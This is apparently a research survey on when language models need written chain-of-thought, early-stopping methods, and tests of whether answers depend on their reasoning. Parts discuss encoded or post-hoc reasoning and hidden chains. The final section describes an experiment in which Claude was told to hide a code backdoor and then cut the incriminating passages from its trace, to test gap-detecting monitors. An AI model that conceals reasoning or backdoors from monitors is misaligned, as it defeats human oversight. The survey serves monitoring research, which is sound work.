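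Most of the remaining waste comes from the gate calling for a trace when the model's direct answer was already right. For Qwen3-32B, this happened on 44.4% of all questions. Another 12.1% were wrong with or without a trace, but low confidence sends such questions to written reasoning anyway. The gate skipped a trace that would have corrected a wrong answer on only 1.3% of questions.

The oracle reached 87.9% with Qwen3-32B, 4.1 points above reasoning on every question, because it keeps every direct answer that happens to be right. Those include lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which no measure of confidence can identify, so the oracle's results are not a realistic target.

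### Stopping partway

A third option is to let the model start reasoning and stop it once the answer seems settled. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) treats the choice between reasoning and answering directly as a harder version of this stopping problem, in which the decision comes at step zero, before there is any reasoning to examine.

Dynasor, introduced in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024), is a widely used stopping method that needs no training:

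1. At regular intervals, interrupt the trace and add a phrase that prompts the model for its final answer.
2. Record the answer and compare it with the previous ones.
3. If the model gives the same answer several times in a row, stop. An answer that comes with a word such as "wait" counts as uncertain.
4. Otherwise, return to the trace and continue.

*Reasoning Without Self-Doubt* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method saves up to 29% of tokens on mathematics problems while maintaining accuracy. The original paper also argues that as the number of matching answers grows, the repeated answer converges to the one the full trace would have given. That argument concerns many repetitions, but a practical rule may stop after three.

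*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) shows that three matching answers can be too few to justify stopping. In its experiments, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters was prompted for its answer every 64 tokens. On one mathematics problem, the model answered 0 the first 27 times, then switched between other answers and finished with −24/25. A rule that needs three matching answers would have stopped the reasoning after 192 of its 3,683 tokens. On another problem, the model answered D from token 384 to token 1,600, and gave the correct value, 1/8, only at the last check. The letter D was a plausible completion of the prompt but was unrelated to the problem.

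These selected cases show that a repeated answer can be a default the model gives whenever someone interrupts it, but they don't show how often such failures happen. In a third case, stopping early replaced one wrong answer with another, which saved tokens without lowering accuracy.

Other methods use confidence instead of repetition. HALT-CoT stops when the entropy of the answer distribution falls below a threshold, and David cites a saving of 15% to 30% of tokens on GSM8K with a loss of about 0.4 points. In Thought Calibration, as *TERMINATOR* (2026) describes it, a linear probe scores each step, and the threshold is set by the highest risk of stopping wrongly that the operator will accept. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) track confidence along the trace and observe that correct traces often reach a confident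 answer early, while incorrect ones tend to be long and have less reliable confidence. Their method uses 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning.

### Reasoning after a forced stop

Many of these methods end a trace by inserting the end-of-thinking marker. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that a model may keep reasoning in the answer section and then write a second end-of-thinking marker when it finishes.

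They tested four models on five sets of mathematics and science questions. Besides Dynasor, they used DEER, which prompts the model for an answer whenever it writes "Wait" and stops the reasoning if the model's confidence exceeds 0.95. In another condition, they gave the model an empty reasoning section, so it had to start with its answer. Each cell gives average accuracy, followed by the average number of tokens in the reasoning and answer sections combined.

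| Model | Full reasoning | Dynasor | DEER | Empty reasoning section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) | 51.7% / 6,404 | 43.2% / 4,074 | 42.5% / 5,216 | 33.1% / 2,138 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 76.9% / 4,703 | 74.0% / 4,045 | 73.3% / 4,514 | 57.7% / 1,004 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.5% / 6,332 | 73.3% / 3,790 | 82.9% / 4,660 | 67.2% / 2,903 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.1% / 5,504 | 84.2% / 4,147 | 83.2% / 4,989 | 79.7% / 4,794 |

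For the 14B DeepSeek model, Dynasor shortened the reasoning section by 45%, from 4,156 tokens to 2,284. But the answer section grew from 547 tokens to 1,761, so the total fell by only 14%. Counting only the tokens before the marker would have tripled the apparent saving. (Koh and colleagues let the model write a full answer after the stop. A version of Dynasor that used the last recorded answer would avoid this cost, but it would also lose any later corrections.)

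The second marker appeared in 28.4% of this model's responses with Dynasor and 16.3% with DEER. The figures were 22.8% and 33.9% for QwQ-32B, and below 3% for the other two models. The marker never appeared when a model ended its reasoning by itself. On MATH-500, it became more common as DEER cut more of the trace, reaching about 40% when almost the whole trace was cut.

The text before the second marker looks like the missing reasoning. It contains nearly all of the "Wait" tokens in the answer section, and its length correlates with the number of reasoning tokens that the early stop avoided (0.67 over 168 responses).

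Koh and colleagues then made the stop more effective by increasing later tokens' attention to the inserted marker. In the 14B DeepSeek model with DEER, the share of responses with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer section shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Average accuracy rose slightly, but among the 178 responses that had originally carried on reasoning, correct answers fell from 155 to 135 (calculated from their results for each dataset). The extra text had been helping those responses, so their original accuracy doesn't show that the trace was already sufficient when DEER stopped it.

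Forbidding the second marker made the model write even longer answers, averaging 2,189 tokens, and lowered accuracy to 69.4%. Adding a phrase before the first marker to announce the answer almost eliminated second markers, cut the answer section to 444 tokens and kept accuracy at 74.6%.

A model given an empty reasoning section may still reason in its answer, so "no reasoning" needs checking. QwQ-32B wrote 4,794 tokens after the empty section, almost as many as with full reasoning, and added a second marker in 60.3% of its responses. Qwen3-14B wrote 2,903 tokens and never added a second marker, so the absence of one doesn't prove that the model answered directly. The prompt asked all the models to reason step by step, which they could also do in the answer section.

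A comparison of accuracy with and without reasoning has to control what the model writes in its answer, because the model could write out its reasoning there. Xu and colleagues asked for only the option letter or the answer word, and Qwen3-32B scored at chance on Parity, Cycle and Subsum, which is good evidence that it answered without written steps. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also asked for only the final answer. A simple check is to limit the answer to a few tokens and include a task like Parity, on which a model that can't write out its work should do no better than chance.

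### Training a model to choose

Researchers can train a model to decide when to reason instead of setting a threshold. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters when to reason and for how long. The model was trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems.

They first had a reference model attempt each problem several times, and recorded its success rate, scaled to at most about 0.9 ($\alpha$), and its average response length ($\tau$). During training, every right answer earned a basic reward plus a bonus proportional to $\lambda$. For a direct answer, $\lambda$ is 1. For a response of $T$ tokens with written reasoning, it is

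$$\lambda = e^{-\alpha T/\tau}$$

A response of average length gets a $\lambda$ of 0.41 on a problem that the reference model always solves, and 0.80 on one that it solves a quarter of the time. Long reasoning therefore reduces the bonus more on easy problems. Wrong answers get no bonus, even if they are short. To make sure the model tried both reasoning and answering directly, Shim and colleagues forced it to answer directly in half of the training attempts.

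The trained model learned to choose written reasoning more often for harder problems, from about 20% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 to more than 70% of the hardest. On the easiest, it used 619 tokens per response, compared with 1,199 before training, and got 95.8% right. That is still a lot of tokens for a model that skipped its reasoning section on about 80% of these problems. Its "direct" answers probably contain a good deal of working, much like the responses that followed Koh and colleagues' empty reasoning section.

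The table compares it with models trained on the same problems. DeepScaleR was trained with reinforcement learning without a choice between modes, while AdaptThink and Thinkless are earlier methods for teaching a model to make that choice. Each cell gives the percentage of problems with at least one right answer in three attempts, then the tokens per response. GSM-Plus contains altered grade-school problems.

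| Model | GSM-Plus | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 79.4% / 590 | 46.0% / 14,195 |
| DeepScaleR | 85.4% / 1,358 | 58.0% / 8,473 |
| AdaptThink | 83.6% / 716 | 44.7% / 5,806 |
| Thinkless | 85.8% / 1,799 | 46.7% / 11,023 |
| When2Think | 85.7% / 1,052 | 56.0% / 10,236 |
| When2Think, always reasoning | 86.8% / 1,652 | 57.3% / 10,046 |

Shim and colleagues emphasise the AIME result, a gain of 10 points with 27.9% fewer tokens. The trained model chose written reasoning for every AIME problem, so leaving it out did not cause either change. DeepScaleR did about as well with fewer tokens, so most of the gain over the original model probably comes from further training on mathematics.

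The choice between modes is easier to judge on GSM-Plus, where the full model used 36% fewer tokens than the version that always reasons and scored 1.1 points lower. This reduction in tokens is much larger than the one Xu and colleagues' rule achieved. The method works without a fixed list of answers, but it requires retraining the model on problems whose answers a program can check. Shim and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work.

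## Testing whether the answer depended on the written reasoning

If a model answers a set of questions equally well with and without a trace, it didn't need the traces for its accuracy, but it may still have used them when it wrote them. In the pencil example, a model might be able to answer 50 directly. When it writes "3 × 14 = 42", it might still take the 42 from the text and add 8. Changing the 42 to 45 would show this, because the model would then answer 53.

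Equal accuracy with and without the written reasoning doesn't show that the answers were the same. Out of 100 questions, the reasoning might change ten answers from wrong to right and ten others from right to wrong, which would leave accuracy unchanged. The test therefore has to compare the two answers to each question.

A chain is necessary for an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. It is used if different text in the chain would have led to a different answer. This gives four cases:

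| | Used | Unused |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessary** | The model can't work out 3 × 14 without writing it down, and adds 8 to the written 42 | Ruled out by the definitions |
| **Unnecessary** | The model could answer 50 directly, but adds 8 to the written 42 anyway | The model gets 50 from the question, whatever it writes |

If a model needs its chain of reasoning to reach an answer, the answer depends on that chain, because removing the chain is one way of changing its text. Two cases look like exceptions. First, tokens give a model extra positions to compute at, whatever the words are. Pfau and colleagues trained models that stayed accurate with rows of dots in place of a chain, so those models needed the positions but not any reasoning in words. Second, a model that nearly always answers after a chain may fail without one because the format is unfamiliar.

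Apart from these exceptions, a test that removes the chain can show that the model used it, but can't show that the model ignored it. Other tests change something else and support other conclusions:

| Test | What it changes | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole chain | All the text between question and answer | If accuracy falls, the model needed the chain |
| Editing one step | One written value | If the answer follows the edit, the model used that value |
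| Patching hidden states | The states at the chain's positions in one layer | If the answer becomes much less probable, it depended on those states |
| Reading the answer early | Nothing | If a probe succeeds, information about the answer was present before the text stated it |
| Comparing behaviour across prompts | The instruction to reason or not | If behaviour matches the reasoning prompt, the model probably handles the question in a similar way |

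### Replacing the chain

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, let a model finish its chain, replace the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, and make the model answer at once. They call the loss of accuracy the load-bearing gap. With $\mathrm{succ}(\pi)$ for the accuracy of model $\pi$ and $\pi^\Phi$ for the same model after replacement $\Phi$:

$$\Delta_\Phi(\pi) = \mathrm{succ}(\pi) - \mathrm{succ}(\pi^\Phi)$$

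They also prove how large this gap has to be on some tasks. One pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it behaves like a shallow circuit that can grow wider with a longer input but not deeper. Writing tokens adds depth because each new token can build on earlier ones. Filler doesn't add this depth because its content doesn't depend on the model's earlier steps.

The best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on a task is the task's ceiling. The theorem states that a model's accuracy after the replacement can't exceed this ceiling, however the model was trained:

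$$\Delta_\Phi(\pi) \ge \mathrm{succ}(\pi) - \text{ceiling}$$

If accuracy with a replaced chain has a ceiling of 0.25 and the model scores 0.95 with its own chain, replacing the chain must lower accuracy by at least 0.70. On a "maximally serial" task, the ceiling is essentially chance, so all of the model's accuracy above chance depends on the chain's contents.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a context at most polynomial in the input length $n$, and numbers stored with a precision that grows only like $\log n$. The definition of a maximally serial task concerns only inputs above some length, which depends on the size of the circuit. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether a particular model needs a chain for a particular school word problem.

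The main test case is a puzzle about the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself, which form a group called $A_5$. The model gets a list of $n$ rotations and has to name the single rotation that results from applying them in order. He and colleagues treat this task as maximally serial, citing a result by Miles and Viola. Barrington showed in 1989 that computing such products is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. The classification therefore depends on the conjecture that the shallow circuits in the theorem, called TC⁰, can't solve everything in NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

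Small four-layer transformers trained to write the running product after each rotation solved every length from 8 to 128. When the chain was replaced, their accuracy was between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from guessing. This matches the prediction, but the limit on what a single pass can compute can't explain the failures at shorter lengths. A four-layer model trained without a chain could track about 30 rotations, so a single pass can easily handle eight. The chain-trained model failed at that length because it had learned to rely on its chain.

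A similar problem affects the test of Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B got 62% right on four rotations with its full chain, and no model exceeded 3% at any length without one. But the models did just as badly without a chain on two other groups whose ceiling is 1. The failures without a chain show that these models needed one, but they aren't evidence that the models needed it because the task is serial.

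The ceiling is unknown for mathematics problems. Replacing the chain with filler reduced the accuracy of four open reasoning models on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 0.82. The unfamiliar text probably caused some of this loss, but no single kind of filler was responsible, since four different replacements gave results within 0.11 of one another. Losses this large are strong evidence that the models used their chains on many of these problems.

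### Using the chain or copying its last line

Using the chain can mean very little, because a model that copies "so the answer is 50" from the end of its trace has used the trace. He and colleagues also cut Qwen3-32B's chains short on AIME 2024 and recorded how often the remaining text already contained the answer:

| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
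| 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

The two columns rise together, which suggests that the model mostly answers correctly when it can find the answer in the text. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045 on any model and benchmark, which supports this interpretation. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain did, even though the answer string survived in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.

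The sentence shuffle came after the model had written everything, including the conclusion, so the order of the reasoning could still have been essential while the model was working towards that conclusion. To test whether it was, a researcher has to change an early step, delete everything after it and let the model write the rest again.

### Patching hidden states

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues leave the text alone and change the model's hidden states at the chain's positions, as described earlier. For layer $\ell$, let $\Delta_{\text{chain}}$ be the drop in the log-probability of the reference answer after they overwrite the chain's states, and $\Delta_{\text{control}}$ the average drop after they overwrite the same number of random positions elsewhere. Negative drops count as zero. Their CoT Mediation Index is

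$$\mathrm{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{chain}}-\Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{chain}}+\Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

The index is set to zero if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and the denominator is kept at 0.001 or above.

Drops of 3.0 and 1.0 give an index of 0.5, and so do drops of 0.003 and 0.001. But a drop of 3.0 makes the answer about twenty times less likely, while a drop of 0.003 makes it 0.3% less likely. The index measures how specific the effect is to the chain's positions, not how large it is, so anyone using it also needs to report the raw drops.

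The results vary greatly by layer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, the index was above zero in 20 of Phi-4-mini-reasoning's 32 layers, including the last eleven. It was above zero in only the first three layers of DialoGPT-large, one layer of Qwen3-8B and no layers of Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call near-zero results like these "bypass regimes", but their warning about copying at earlier layers applies here too.

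The data have more serious problems. For the 20 StrategyQA questions, the "chain" consists of facts and supporting material from the dataset, so the test never examined reasoning that the models wrote. For the ten questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, the prompt contained only "Let's think step by step" with no reasoning after it. The index was almost zero for all ten, but there was no chain for the model to bypass.

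The third experiment used 20 GSM8K problems with written solutions, and the index ranged from 0 to 0.868. It tested DialoGPT-large, an old conversational model that gave the correct answers probabilities below 1% when given only the question. The run without a chain is also shorter than the run with one, so a state at the same position belongs to a different word or doesn't exist.

Patching can provide good causal evidence because it leaves the visible text unchanged and includes a control. But these experiments don't support ranking models by how much they use their written reasoning, and a near-zero index for Qwen3-4B isn't evidence that it ignores its reasoning.

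### When the answer becomes available

If a model has settled on an answer before it writes the chain, the chain can't have produced that answer. *Reasoning Theater* looks for this by comparing three predictions of the final answer at many points in a trace:

1. An attention probe reads the hidden states so far.
2. The researchers cut the trace at that point and make the model choose an option.
3. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the answer the trace has reached, or responds "N/A" if it hasn't reached one.

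The probe and the forced answers both succeeded early on MMLU but only gradually on GPQA-Diamond. The text monitor lagged well behind both on MMLU, but on GPQA-Diamond its accuracy rose along with theirs. The study measures the gap between the probe and the monitor as the difference in how fast their accuracy rises. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker for that model. Part of each gap may also come from the monitor's instructions, which let it withhold an answer until the text commits to one.

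The probe can also end a trace early. In this test, the researchers took the probe's prediction as the answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%. The authors' summary on the website of Goodfire, an AI research company, gives these *Reasoning Theater* results:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved on MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Share of original accuracy kept on MMLU | 96.7% | 94.9% |
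| Tokens saved on GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| Share of original accuracy kept on GPQA-Diamond | 100.8% | 98.2% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 80%" on MMLU doesn't come from this threshold. If DeepSeek-R1 got about 90% of the 528 MMLU test questions right, keeping 96.7% of its accuracy would mean a small loss of about 16 right answers.

Early exit shows that the rest of the chain was usually unnecessary, but it can't show that the model would have ignored the rest, because the model never wrote it in that condition. An answer at 95% confidence may still change if the model notices a mistake while writing the next paragraph.

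One of the study's examples shows that a confident probe reading can be only a guess. DeepSeek-R1 gets a question about what a Python 3 command outputs. The probe at first predicts option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rises to 90% as the model goes through the options. At step 38 the reasoning identifies the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction switches to C. Stopping the reasoning at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer, so the text after that point clearly mattered.

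In another example, a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence is above 90% from the start. The model writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changes. This fits the idea of a performance much better. But the probe alone can't show whether the model would have changed its answer if it had found a reason to choose another option during one of those passes.

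The same caution applies to answers that a probe can read before the chain begins. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, concludes from such readings that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write the chain. But the probe could equally be reading a strong first guess that the chain could still overturn. The paper's steering experiments, described earlier, are better evidence because they change the hidden states.

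Words such as "wait" might indicate that a model is still undecided. *Reasoning Theater* found that a probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU. Changes of direction, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, occurred 0.020 times per step in these traces and 0.045 times per step in the others. According to the abstract, such changes occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. But if traces in both groups were equally long, about a quarter of the changes would occur in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high.

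The timing within a trace was inconsistent too. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as in stretches without one. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS seemed to reconsider before the shifts. The results also depended on the length of the window, so a "wait" can't be matched reliably to a change in the model's internal prediction.

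### Counting the steps where text and prediction disagree

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked at every step whether the model had internally committed to the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text so far. They tested nine models on seven benchmarks, and counted a model as committed if the logit lens estimate of the probability of the correct answer's token exceeded 0.3. The two labels agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches their detectors flagged, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", where the internal probability barely changed while the text continued.

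This doesn't mean that 38.1% of steps came after the model had settled on an answer. A mismatch can go in either direction, and the logit lens tends to show the word the model is about to write. Suppose a ten-step trace states "50" first at step 3 and again at step 10, and the probability of "50" is high only at those two steps. The labels agree at steps 1, 2, 3 and 10, for a score of 40%. At the other six steps, the text has already stated the answer but its internal probability is low. Such steps could count as "confabulated" because the probability hardly changes, although nothing shows that the model had settled on the answer early.

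Both labels also track the *correct* answer rather than the one the model eventually gives, so the measure can't detect when a model settled on a wrong answer.

The scores suggest a measurement problem. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 with 7 billion parameters, 0.193 with 14 billion and 0.897 with 32 billion. It seems more likely that the models format their answers differently than that only the middle-sized model writes its reasoning so differently from its internal state. Scores also varied greatly by benchmark. On ProsQA, a planning task, they were between 0.044 and 0.365.

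Li, Yang and colleagues tested in several ways whether the flagged steps mattered. In one test, they projected the direction of the answer token out of the hidden states, and up to 55% of answers switched between right and wrong. That figure comes from 20 questions and the strongest of several settings. The result also doesn't show when the model chose its answer, because removing the direction that helps a model write a word makes the word harder to write no matter when the model chose it.

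In another check, they found that accuracy was 0.078 higher when they cut traces at a confabulated step than when they cut the same traces at a random step. They argue that cutting at an important step should not help. But if confabulated steps tend to come late, cutting there leaves more of the chain, which would raise accuracy by itself. A fair control would be to cut at another step at the same depth.

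A more informative test is to replace the text of confabulated steps with other text. This changed accuracy by only −0.002, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. On average, the content of the confabulated steps therefore contributed very little to accuracy.

These steps may still have been checks. A model that gets 50 and adds 42 and 8 again will usually get 50 again, so the check changes nothing. A check that did change the answer would shift the internal probability, so the detector would probably not label it confabulated. This selection partly explains why the committed answer never changed during these steps in 314 traces. A better test would plant a mistake just before the model's check, such as changing the 50 to 53, and count how often the model catches it.

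Another result in the study is evidence against reading low agreement as a sign of unused chains. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, agreement was lower where the chain improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42). ProsQA strongly influenced this result, and a rank correlation of −0.25 was not statistically significant. But a chain that raises accuracy must be used on at least some questions, so if low agreement meant disuse, the correlation should have been positive.

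### Comparing behaviour across prompts

Researchers can also look for reasoning that nobody asked for. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models with Linguistic, Behavioral, and Mechanistic* *Indicators*, give a model the same question with three prompts. One asks for step-by-step reasoning, one forbids it, and a neutral one says nothing about it. Their Hidden CoT Detection Score measures which of the other two conditions the neutral one resembles:

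$$\mathrm{HCDS} = D(\text{neutral},\ \text{no reasoning}) - D(\text{neutral},\ \text{reasoning})$$

$D$ is the distance between two sets of values for the same six features: time per output token, average entropy, the trend in entropy, agreement across paraphrases of the question, sensitivity to an irrelevant added sentence, and the loss of accuracy after suppressing internal states at influential steps. A positive score means the neutral response is closer to the reasoning response.

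Most of these features depend on response length, so Singh and colleagues subtracted a linear trend in log length. They also had to change the prompt for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which averaged 575 tokens on GSM8K even when told not to reason. They inserted a finished reasoning section in both the neutral and no-reasoning conditions, so the model started with its answer.

On 50 GSM8K problems, the adjusted scores were +1.87 for this model and +1.41 for its instruction-tuned sibling, both clearly above zero. Simple sums and factual questions were the negative controls, since they shouldn't need several steps. The score was significantly positive in five of the eight control tests before the length adjustment and in one afterwards. That one had a p-value of 0.046, which could easily be chance among eight tests.

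That suggests few false positives, but the study doesn't estimate false negatives because it has no set of responses known to contain hidden reasoning. The length adjustment, a fitted line, also can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of the prompt, because the no-reasoning and neutral responses don't overlap in length. Almost all the measured no-reasoning responses were five or six tokens long, while neutral responses were typically hundreds of tokens long.

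The neutral responses are long, probably because the models write out much of their working, so the reasoning may not be hidden at all. The one feature that intervenes on internal states adds almost nothing. It could be computed in 41% of cases on the main system, and 86% of those values were exactly zero. Singh and colleagues say the score doesn't prove that an unexposed trace exists. The score also can't show whether an answer depended on a trace the model did write.

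### Three measures for three kinds of failure

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, combine three edits to distinguish different problems. They record the probability of the model's answer after its own chain, $p_{\text{orig}}$, and again after an edit, $p_{\text{edit}}$. Necessity removes the chain, and Substantivity replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated task. Both use the same formula:

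$$\frac{\log p_{\text{orig}}-\log p_{\text{edit}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}}+\log p_{\text{edit}})}$$

Paraphrasability rewords the chain without changing its meaning and reverses the sign of the numerator, so a negative value means that rewording made the answer less probable. The expected results are:

| Kind of chain | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
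| Encoded: the wording carries a private code | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised: the model computes while writing irrelevant text | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Post-hoc: the model justifies an answer it already has | Near zero | No prediction | No prediction |

The internalised row is the earlier case of a model that needs the positions but not the words. Unlike simply removing the text, this method can distinguish that case from a healthy chain.

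The formula can make an unnecessary chain look necessary when the model is nearly certain of its answer. If removing the chain lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, Necessity is 0.91. If the probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, Necessity is still 0.83, although the model would almost always give the same answer without the chain. This case is common because the answer's probability is often close to 1 after a finished chain.

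To validate the measures, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to show each problem. They used three tasks with 5,000 examples each: making a binary string alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. The encoded version learned to write with a fixed codebook. The internalised version learned to write reasoning from one of the other tasks before its answer. The post-hoc version had the correct answer in its prompt.

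As training progressed, each measure moved away from its starting value in the version it was meant to detect. The signal for encoded reasoning was clearest early and then weakened on one task. The study reports these shifts as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation, but doesn't set thresholds or give false-positive and false-negative rates. A *d* of 1 between two bell-shaped distributions of equal width corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, so any threshold would misclassify many individual chains.

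The post-hoc test is also easier than it sounds, because the answer stays in the prompt when the researchers remove the chain, and the model can copy it. Necessity correctly detects that the chain is unnecessary, but the model might still have read the chain when it had one. The internalised version has a similar advantage, because the irrelevant text in the Substantivity test resembles what that model learned to write.

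Liu, Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that removing or replacing a chain of reasoning may create a more unusual input for some models than for others. A model with rigid response patterns could then look more dependent on its reasoning than it is. Comparing each model with its own earlier version reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because training can change those patterns too.

### Editing one step

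Changing a value and checking for the answer that should follow deals with several of these objections. For a single pencil trace, the test could run like this:

1. Pick a written value that the rest of the argument needs, such as the 42 in "3 × 14 = 42", and work out what a different value would lead to. With 45, the answer should be 53.
2. Make the change, delete everything after it, and let the model continue many times.
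3. Do the same from the unedited line, to see how much the answer varies by itself.
4. Do the same from a reworded line with the correct value, such as "three fourteens make 42", to see whether unfamiliar text does any harm.
5. Compare how often the model answers 53 in each condition.

The test needs to count answers of 53, not just wrong answers, because an unusual input might cause almost any mistake but would rarely cause this one. If the model answers 53 in 70% of continuations with the edit and almost never without it, then it was using the written value, even if it could have answered 50 without a chain.

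An answer of 50 is harder to interpret. If the model writes "wait, 3 × 14 is 42", it read the edited line and corrected it. If it goes on to 50 without comment, the answer probably didn't depend on that line, though it may have depended on others. The test also requires predicting how an edited step should change the answer, which is easy in arithmetic but much harder in an argument about history or law.

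## Finding steps missing from written reasoning

Researchers can edit only the steps a model wrote down. To find a missing step, they first have to decide what counts as missing, then work from the lines around the gap.

### Missing for whom?

Suppose pencils come in boxes of 14, and a teacher wants to share them equally among 24 children with none left over. A model asked for the smallest number of boxes writes: "12 boxes hold 168 pencils, which is 7 each. No smaller number of boxes works, so the answer is 12."

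| Target | What is missing |
|---|---|
| What a young reader needs | 12 × 14 = 168 and 168 ÷ 24 = 7 |
| What the proof needs | 14 and 24 share only the factor 2, so the number of boxes must be a multiple of 12 |
| What the model computed without writing | Unknown. It may have found the common factor in its hidden states, or guessed 12 because it is half of 24 |

Both sentences state a result without showing the steps behind it. Leaving out the multiplication is harmless because most readers can redo it, but the claim about smaller numbers needs an argument. For a class of 20, the model might write "20 boxes hold 280 pencils, which is 14 each. No smaller number of boxes works." Since 10 boxes give each child 7 pencils, that claim would be false, though worded exactly like the true one.

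Published definitions of a missing step differ. *Mind the Gap* defines a leap as any place where a function $V(s_k, s_{k+1})$ is false. The function is true when the move from one step to the next is sound and detailed enough, but the definition doesn't specify how much detail is enough. *StepGap* (2026), which checks answers based on web searches, requires each claim to follow from the evidence retrieved so far. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) rates how hard a transition would be for a small language model to follow.

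*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a rubric to score whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed, but the rubric gives full marks when a reader can follow the trace without any extra reasoning. These can differ because the model could have needed less reasoning than the reader does, or quite different reasoning.

### Predicting the next part with a smaller model

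Ivanova, Wong and colleagues, in a post on the forum LessWrong, look for gaps with a second, smaller model. They reason that if a trace leaves out a step, whatever comes next should be harder to predict. The simpler version of their method works on tokens:

1. Take a finished trace from the larger model, in their case Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Run it through the smaller model, QwQ-32B, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it.
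3. Take the negative logarithm of that probability as the predictor's loss. An unexpected rise suggests that something before the token is missing.
4. Average the losses over the trace and convert the result to perplexity.

The last step averages over the whole trace, which hides single gaps, so finding one requires the losses at individual positions. Suppose the predictor gives a high probability to "3 × 14" and only 0.02 to "50", but the trace jumps straight to "50". The loss there is 3.9, compared with 0.01 if the trace had included the working.

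Loss can also be high simply because many wordings are plausible. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a student model's loss on a teacher's trace with the student's entropy, which is the average loss expected under the student's own predictions. If ten phrasings are equally likely, the loss and entropy are both 2.3, so the loss is not unusual. At the jump to "50", the entropy could be as low as 0.1, so a loss of 3.9 is unusually high.

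The second version of Ivanova and colleagues' method works on sentences. The predictor reads the first $i$ sentences and writes the next one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is also given the finished trace, then judges whether the predicted sentence captures the core of the real next step. The trace's score is the share of sentences that the predictor gets right.

### Random cuts and purposeful ones

Ivanova and colleagues made test reasoning traces by having Claude solve programming problems. In some cases, they also told it to hide a backdoor, a secret input that makes the program return a wrong answer. They then removed random pieces from both honest and backdoor traces. For a more realistic test, they had Claude cut the passages that discussed the backdoor.

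The sentence version separated honest traces from randomly cut ones almost perfectly. The token version was noisier, although average perplexity rose with the share of text removed. The baseline was to ask Qwen3-8B whether a trace had skipped steps. The model answered yes for 13% of untouched honest traces and 31% of those with a removal rate of 20%.

The random cuts may be unusually easy to find. If the predictor writes the deleted sentence, the judge will probably mark the prediction wrong because the trace continues with a later sentence. The method could therefore detect the loss of a trivial sentence as easily as the loss of an essential one.

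The purposeful cuts removed the incriminating passages from backdoor traces. The sentence version separated these cut traces from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.925, while the token version did little better than chance. But the 0.925 may not come from gaps. Removing the passages made the backdoor traces easier to predict than before, though still harder than honest ones. The remaining difference could come from the gaps or from remnants of the backdoor plan that Claude failed to remove, as Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge. Cutting equally long passages from honest traces would be a useful control.

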